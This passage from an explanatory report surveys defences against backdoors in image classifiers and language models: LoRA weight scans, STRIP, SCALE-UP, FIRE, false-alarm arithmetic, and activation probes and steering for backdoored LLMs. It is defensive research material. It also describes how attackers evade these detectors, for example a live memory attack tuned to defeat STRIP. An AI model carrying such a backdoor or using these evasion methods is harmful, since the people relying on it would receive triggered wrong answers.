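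Other weight scans work on LoRA adapters, small files of weight changes that people add to a base model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that its detector perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters in held-out tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The paper leaves attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found that such results may not transfer to other model or adapter sizes. One statistic's AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion, though the exact figure for the larger model is uncertain because the test included only four clean adapters. Even on the smaller model, a threshold set for one adapter size missed every backdoor in smaller adapters and flagged every clean larger adapter. A detector that ran the model on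 test prompts transferred to the larger model without adjustment.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that also identifies part of the trigger. It measures how strongly the changes made by fine-tuning act on each token, compared with the changes in clean fine-tuned reference models. Its top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. When training settings differed from those of the reference models, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but rescaling the changes removed those errors. It did not identify the trigger in any of the eight models trained to evade it.

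That method needs a trusted copy of the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, so it helps when the defender has no record of the final weights but still has the base model. The language-model studies cited here examined backdoors inserted during training, and none tested whether a weight scan could find a backdoor made by flipping bits in a running chatbot.

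## Can inputs that carry a trigger be caught as they arrive?

A post-deployment backdoor does harm only when an input with the trigger arrives, so a defender can test each incoming photograph and hold back the model's answer if the photograph seems to contain a trigger. This test also applies to a backdoor that was already in the model file when it was scanned, which an integrity check would miss.

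In published tests on image classifiers, simple methods caught nearly every photograph with a patch trigger. These methods are much less useful when triggers are rare, because almost all alarms are then false. Most of the tests used backdoors inserted during training, so they are only partial evidence about models altered after deployment.

### STRIP: blending the photograph with others

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests an incoming image by blending it with others and checking whether the classifier's prediction stays the same. Blending an ordinary photograph of a stop sign with pictures of other signs makes the prediction uncertain. But if the photograph has the sticker and the classifier has the backdoor, the prediction usually stays "speed limit", because the trigger outweighs everything else in the picture.

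1. Make several copies of the incoming photograph.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean photograph.
3. Run the blended copies through the deployed model and record the probability it gives to each class.
4. Calculate the entropy of each copy's probabilities, and average the results.
5. Flag the photograph if the average is at or below a threshold.

For *N* copies, the average entropy is

H = −(1/N) · Σ_n Σ_i y_{n,i} · log₂ y_{n,i}

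where y_{n,i} is the probability of class *i* for copy *n*. The table works this out for three copies of each photograph. It gives the probabilities of the two likeliest classes and assumes that the others are zero.

| Photograph | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stop sign | 50%, 50% | 70%, 30% | 90%, 10% | 0.78 bits |
| Stop sign with sticker | 99.9%, 0.1% | 99.9%, 0.1% | 99.9%, 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

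The defender needs only clean photographs to set the threshold. They measure the photographs' entropies on the deployed model, fit a normal distribution, and choose the value that 1% of the distribution falls below. In the paper's traffic-sign test, this threshold was 0.081 bits, which would flag only the second photograph in the table.

The formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy, not how much its answer varies between copies. A model that answered "stop", "give way" and "no entry" with 99.9% confidence each time would also score 0.01 bits. STRIP works because blending normally makes a classifier unsure as well as changing its answer.

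Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of image set and trigger, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images each. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed no triggered images in four of them and 1.85% in the fifth, a white square on handwritten digits. (The paper's text says the miss rate was always below 1%, but its detailed results include this exception.)

Unlike Neural Cleanse, STRIP does not need the trigger to be small. It separated all the clean images from the triggered ones when the trigger was a cartoon blended faintly over the whole picture. It also worked on a model with ten triggers, each leading to a different class.

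STRIP is much weaker against class-specific triggers. Gao and colleagues tested one that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but a defender would have needed triggered examples to use that difference. They left this problem to future work.

### SCALE-UP: brightening the photograph

STRIP needs the model's probabilities, which a company that rents access to someone else's model may not receive. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, described a test that uses only the final answers. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, cuts off anything above the maximum brightness, and asks the model to classify each version. The score is the share of versions that get the same answer as the original:

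SPC(x) = (number of versions with C(n·x) = C(x)) / (number of versions)

where C is the classifier and *n* is the multiplier. At a multiplier of 11, any pixel above about 9% of full brightness becomes white, so most of the picture's detail disappears. If a plain stop sign keeps its answer in two of the five versions, it scores 0.4. If the sign with the sticker gets "speed limit" every time, it scores 1.

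The next table gives each test's AUC on CIFAR-10, calculated over photographs instead of models. As before, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| Fixed perturbation over the whole image | 0.671 | 0.830 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 0.475 | 0.925 |
| Different pattern for each image | 0.498 | 0.945 |

For these results, SCALE-UP used 100 clean images per class to correct for classes whose predictions are naturally stable. Without them, its average AUC over six kinds of backdoor fell only slightly, from 0.933 to 0.928.

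A score based on five versions of a photograph has only six possible values, so the defender cannot set the threshold finely. A clean photograph gets the same score as a triggered one if the model gives all five versions the same answer as the original. The correction for classes helps a little, but it cannot distinguish two photographs with the same answer and the same score.

Guo and colleagues also trained a backdoor to evade the test, and the test's AUC fell to 0.467. Adding a little random noise to the photographs made this backdoor's trigger much less effective. A defender could therefore brighten the image and add noise, though an attacker might prepare for both.

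### FIRE: correcting the answer

A car still has to respond correctly to a traffic sign when a detector flags the photograph of it. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to recover the correct answer for photographs that another detector, such as SCALE-UP, has already flagged. FIRE assumes that the trigger shifts the model's internal values in roughly the same direction each time, so it estimates that shift and subtracts it.

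1. Before the service starts, run about 100 clean photographs through the model and average the internal values at five points in the network.
2. When a flagged photograph arrives, make a second version with blurring and altered colours. Triggers tend to suffer more from such changes than the real content does.
3. Update the average internal values for the flagged photographs and for their altered versions.
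4. Estimate the shift as b = ½(flagged average − clean average) + ½(flagged average − altered average).
5. Subtract b from the current photograph's internal values and run the rest of the network.
6. Try the five points in order, and use the first new answer that differs from the original. If none differs, keep the original answer.

FIRE's estimate of the shift does not have to be exact, as the two-feature example from the previous section shows. A stop sign with the trigger had features (3, 2), and the altered model scored it 7 for "stop" and 9 for "speed limit". Suppose FIRE estimates the shift as (0.2, 1.8), when the true shift is (0, 2). The corrected features are (2.8, 0.2), which score 5.7 for "stop" and 0.9 for "speed limit", so the model chooses "stop".

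Ahlers and colleagues first tested the assumption with 100 pairs of clean and triggered photographs. Subtracting the average difference between the pairs at the best point in the network restored accuracy to within one percentage point of normal in 10 of 21 settings. The best point depended on the backdoor. WaNet's warp had to be corrected in the middle of the network, while a patch could usually be removed earlier.

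A real defender has no such pairs. The table shows the results when FIRE had to learn the shift from flagged photographs as they arrived. Each figure is the share of triggered photographs that were labelled correctly, averaged over seven kinds of backdoor. ShrinkPad shrinks the photograph and adds a border. ZIP uses an image-generating model to clean it.

| Model and images | No defence | ShrinkPad | ZIP | FIRE, first photograph | FIRE, tenth photograph | Accuracy without a trigger |
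|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 58.7% | 38.7% | 21.8% | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 8.4% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 55.6% | 65.9% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 57.6% | 37.4% | 23.2% | 72.1% | 91.9% |

By the tenth photograph, FIRE did better than ZIP in all 21 settings. On an Nvidia A100, FIRE took about a quarter of a second to set up and then 11 to 27 milliseconds per photograph, while ZIP took 1.4 to 1.5 seconds per photograph.

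FIRE performs poorly on the first photograph. On CIFAR-10, it recovered fewer than a quarter of the labels, while ShrinkPad recovered more than half in 3 to 5 milliseconds. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer would often succeed. Ahlers and colleagues partly solved this by using ShrinkPad to make the altered version in step 2. FIRE then matched ShrinkPad on the first photograph and outperformed it on later ones for six of the seven backdoors.

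By the tenth photograph, more than a quarter of the corrected answers were still wrong. That is much better than nearly all being wrong, but not reliable enough for use in a car.

### Do these tests work on a model altered after deployment?

The STRIP, SCALE-UP and FIRE papers all tested backdoors inserted during training. Some of their evidence should still apply to models altered after deployment, because the tests examine how the model behaves, not how the backdoor got there. But the tests have to use the running copy of the model. A detector that sent its blended or brightened images to the unaltered file would find nothing. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, brightening affected the predictions of a model with no backdoor in much the same way for clean and triggered photographs.

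*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes models whose backdoor stays dormant until someone converts the weights to a lower-precision format. STRIP could not distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones before the conversion, but it could detect them afterwards because they had low entropy. The backdoor was in the model from the start, but the result supports running STRIP on the deployed version.

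*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales et al., 2020) provides the closest evidence, from an attack on a model in a running program's memory. When the attackers did not try to evade STRIP, triggered inputs had entropies close to zero, which STRIP would detect easily. When they designed the change to evade STRIP, the entropies of clean and triggered inputs became nearly identical. Evading STRIP lowered clean accuracy from 99.12% to 97.36% and attack success from 99.97% to 95.16%. STRIP can therefore work on a model altered in memory, but a prepared attacker with enough control over the weights can defeat it.

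An attacker who can flip only one bit has much less scope to design a backdoor that evades STRIP, but the backdoor might still evade it by accident if blending weakens the trigger too much. In the earlier example with one altered weight, the trigger raised an internal value by 6, and the target class scored 9.3 against 5 for the correct class. If blending halves that rise to 3, the target class scores 1.5 × 3.2 = 4.8, below the correct class's original 5. Blending would probably lower the correct class's score too, so the outcome depends on the model and the trigger. STRIP's success on strongly trained backdoors therefore doesn't show whether it would catch a one-bit backdoor.

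The SCALE-UP test applies better to backdoors inserted after deployment than the theory behind it does. Guo and colleagues prove that triggered images keep the target class when brightened, as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. The proof does not apply to a model altered by a bit flip, because that model had no poisoned training images.

In theory, FIRE is more likely to work against a bit-flip backdoor. Such a backdoor needs both the altered weight and the change that the trigger makes to an internal value, and FIRE tries to subtract that change. If the change is consistent, FIRE should work whether the weight was altered in training or in memory. Ahlers and colleagues did not test altered weights, so this is still a prediction.

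Thresholds and averages set on the clean model should remain roughly valid if the alteration hardly affects ordinary photographs. The defender can check this by periodically remeasuring the entropies of a fixed set of clean photographs. A large shift would itself be a warning. When Gao and colleagues tested a backdoor designed to evade STRIP, clean images averaged over 3 bits instead of the usual 1.1. But the live attack barely changed the entropies, so this check would have missed it.

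A change to the model's structure may be harder to detect than a change to its weights. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) tested STRIP on 20 images with and without the trigger. The two sets of entropies were very similar, and STRIP flagged none of the images. This was a small test of one attack, but Childress and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker can add a small malicious network to a model at deployment, and that its trigger then works every time.

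In some attacks, the victim's input contains no trigger. Childress and colleagues describe a structural backdoor that lets one user change the answers other users receive when the server processes their requests in the same batch. Testing a victim's photograph would find nothing wrong. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes an embedded-device backdoor activated by a physical fault rather than a pattern in the input. A defender would have to look for these attacks in the model or the hardware.

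### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives a million photographs, of which 10 contain the trigger, and a detector finds 95% of triggered photographs but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On average, it will raise 9.5 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 1,050 is real.

In general, if *r* is the share of inputs with the trigger, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

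r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

The next table keeps the detection rate at 95% and changes the other two numbers.

| Triggered photographs per million | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 9.5 | 10 | About 1 in 2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | About 1 in 12 |

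Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would barely help, since it would add only half a true alarm per million photographs. The defender needs a much lower false-alarm rate, and published tests are too small to show that any detector has one. A detector that wrongly flags none of 2,000 clean photographs, as STRIP did in some tests, could still have a false-alarm rate of about 0.15%, which would produce 1,500 false alarms per million.

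At ten seconds per alarm, a person would need about 28 hours to check 10,000 alarms. They would also have to recognise a trigger, which is easy for a yellow sticker but not for a slight warp.

Counting alarms by class does not help much either. If 10,000 false alarms are spread evenly over 43 sign classes, each class gets about 233, and that count normally varies by about 15 either way. Nine or ten extra alarms for "speed limit" would not stand out, but a sudden burst would, so counting is more useful against an attacker who uses the trigger often.

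False alarms are a particular problem for FIRE. Ahlers and colleagues tested it on streams in which up to 20% of the flagged photographs were clean. The clean photographs lowered accuracy on triggered images from 72.8% to 68.5% on the tenth photograph. In the example above, more than 99.9% of the flagged photographs would be clean, so FIRE would estimate the trigger's shift almost entirely from photographs without a trigger.

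FIRE could also make correct answers wrong. It uses the first correction that changes the model's answer, and if the model had already classified a clean photograph correctly, any change is an error. The paper reports accuracy only for triggered photographs, so how often this would happen is unknown. An operator should not let FIRE correct every flagged photograph unless a second test has ruled out most false alarms.

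### How much delay do the tests add?

Gao and colleagues timed STRIP with ten blended copies on a traffic-sign classifier. Making and classifying the copies took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for a normal classification. But *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that STRIP takes more than six times as long as the original model. The difference probably depends on how many copies the defender uses and whether the processor handles them together.

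Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP adds about 5% to the time per photograph when the model classifies all the versions in one batch. That small increase depends on the processor having spare capacity, and a busy server has little. SCALE-UP classifies six versions of each photograph (the original and five brighter ones), so a service that gives 200 answers a second would have to classify 1,200 images a second. With STRIP, using the original and ten copies, it would have to classify 2,200.

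A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 10 centimetres in the 6 milliseconds that STRIP adds. It covers 25 metres in the 1.5 seconds that ZIP can take, which is too far to travel while waiting for a decision about a stop sign.

Services that don't need test results immediately can test inputs later or test only some of them. A photo-sorting service could send its answers at once and test the photographs when its processors are idle. Testing a random tenth of the photographs would cut the computation by 90%, but would also miss 90% of the triggers. That might be enough to discover a trigger that someone uses hundreds of times, but it would probably miss one used only once.

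### What should happen to a flagged photograph?

A second, more specific test can remove most false alarms. To check for a post-deployment backdoor, the operator can run the flagged photograph on a fresh copy of the model, loaded from the scanned file, with the same hardware and software. If the two copies disagree, the running copy has probably changed, and the fresh copy's answer is usually correct.

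A 1% false-alarm rate means running about one photograph in 100 twice. The second run also gives the service an answer it can use immediately. If the two runs disagree, the operator should check the running weights against their trusted record at once.

When the two copies agree, the photograph may still contain a trigger for a backdoor in the original file. The right response then depends on the service. A building's face-recognition system can refuse entry and call a guard. A car could slow down and rely on its map or other sensors, or it could use a corrected answer from ShrinkPad or FIRE as one piece of evidence among several. Rejecting every flagged photograph would be simple, but it would turn away 1% of legitimate users.

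Flagged photographs are also worth keeping. Guo and colleagues describe input detection as a firewall that helps trace malicious inputs to their source. Once an investigator confirms a trigger, searching past photographs for the same pattern could find others that the detector missed.

### Can a monitor catch triggers in a language model?

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP to text. The method replaces some of the words in an input and measures how the predicted class changes. If the trigger word remains, the prediction stays the same. This suits a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. A chatbot's answer is open-ended and normally changes with the wording of the request, so a monitor has no single class to check for stability.

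Researchers have therefore looked at the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text. A common tool is a probe, a simple formula that measures how far the activations lie along a chosen direction. The defender needs examples to choose that direction, which is difficult when the trigger is unknown. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that no substitute collection of texts, however large and varied, can capture unknown backdoors well enough for this purpose, and proposes analysing the weights instead.

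In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons as detectors. They chose the neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without using labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Triggers are harder to detect than harmful text, however, because a trigger can be an ordinary phrase.

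Steering goes further than a probe by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations to change the model's behaviour. FIRE does much the same for images by subtracting the shift the trigger causes. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues described in *Ghost Hunt* an attempt to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The first steering attempt used a probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting backdoored models. It worked no better than random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender would not normally know the trigger.

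These results are evidence against steering as a general repair, but weaker evidence against probes as detectors, because a direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without controlling it. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so an operator who tries steering should read samples of the model's writing as well as check its test scores.

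FIRE may have had an easier task because it works on classifiers with a short list of answers and learns the direction from inputs that another detector has flagged. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one steering direction that made a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found two directions that each produced one task alone but an unrelated task when added together. Subtracting a suspected trigger direction from a chatbot's activations could therefore have unintended effects.

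If a defender could recover the trigger from the model's internals, they could use the better-performing direction in *Ghost Hunt*. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers that are a subject or situation, such as the year being 2028, assuming the defender already knew what the backdoor makes the model do. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

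*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark of detection methods for language models trained on poisoned data, similarly found that some methods could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor. If someone may have altered a chatbot's weights in memory, comparing those weights with a trusted record is therefore a much more dependable test than monitoring the chatbot's activations for an unknown trigger.
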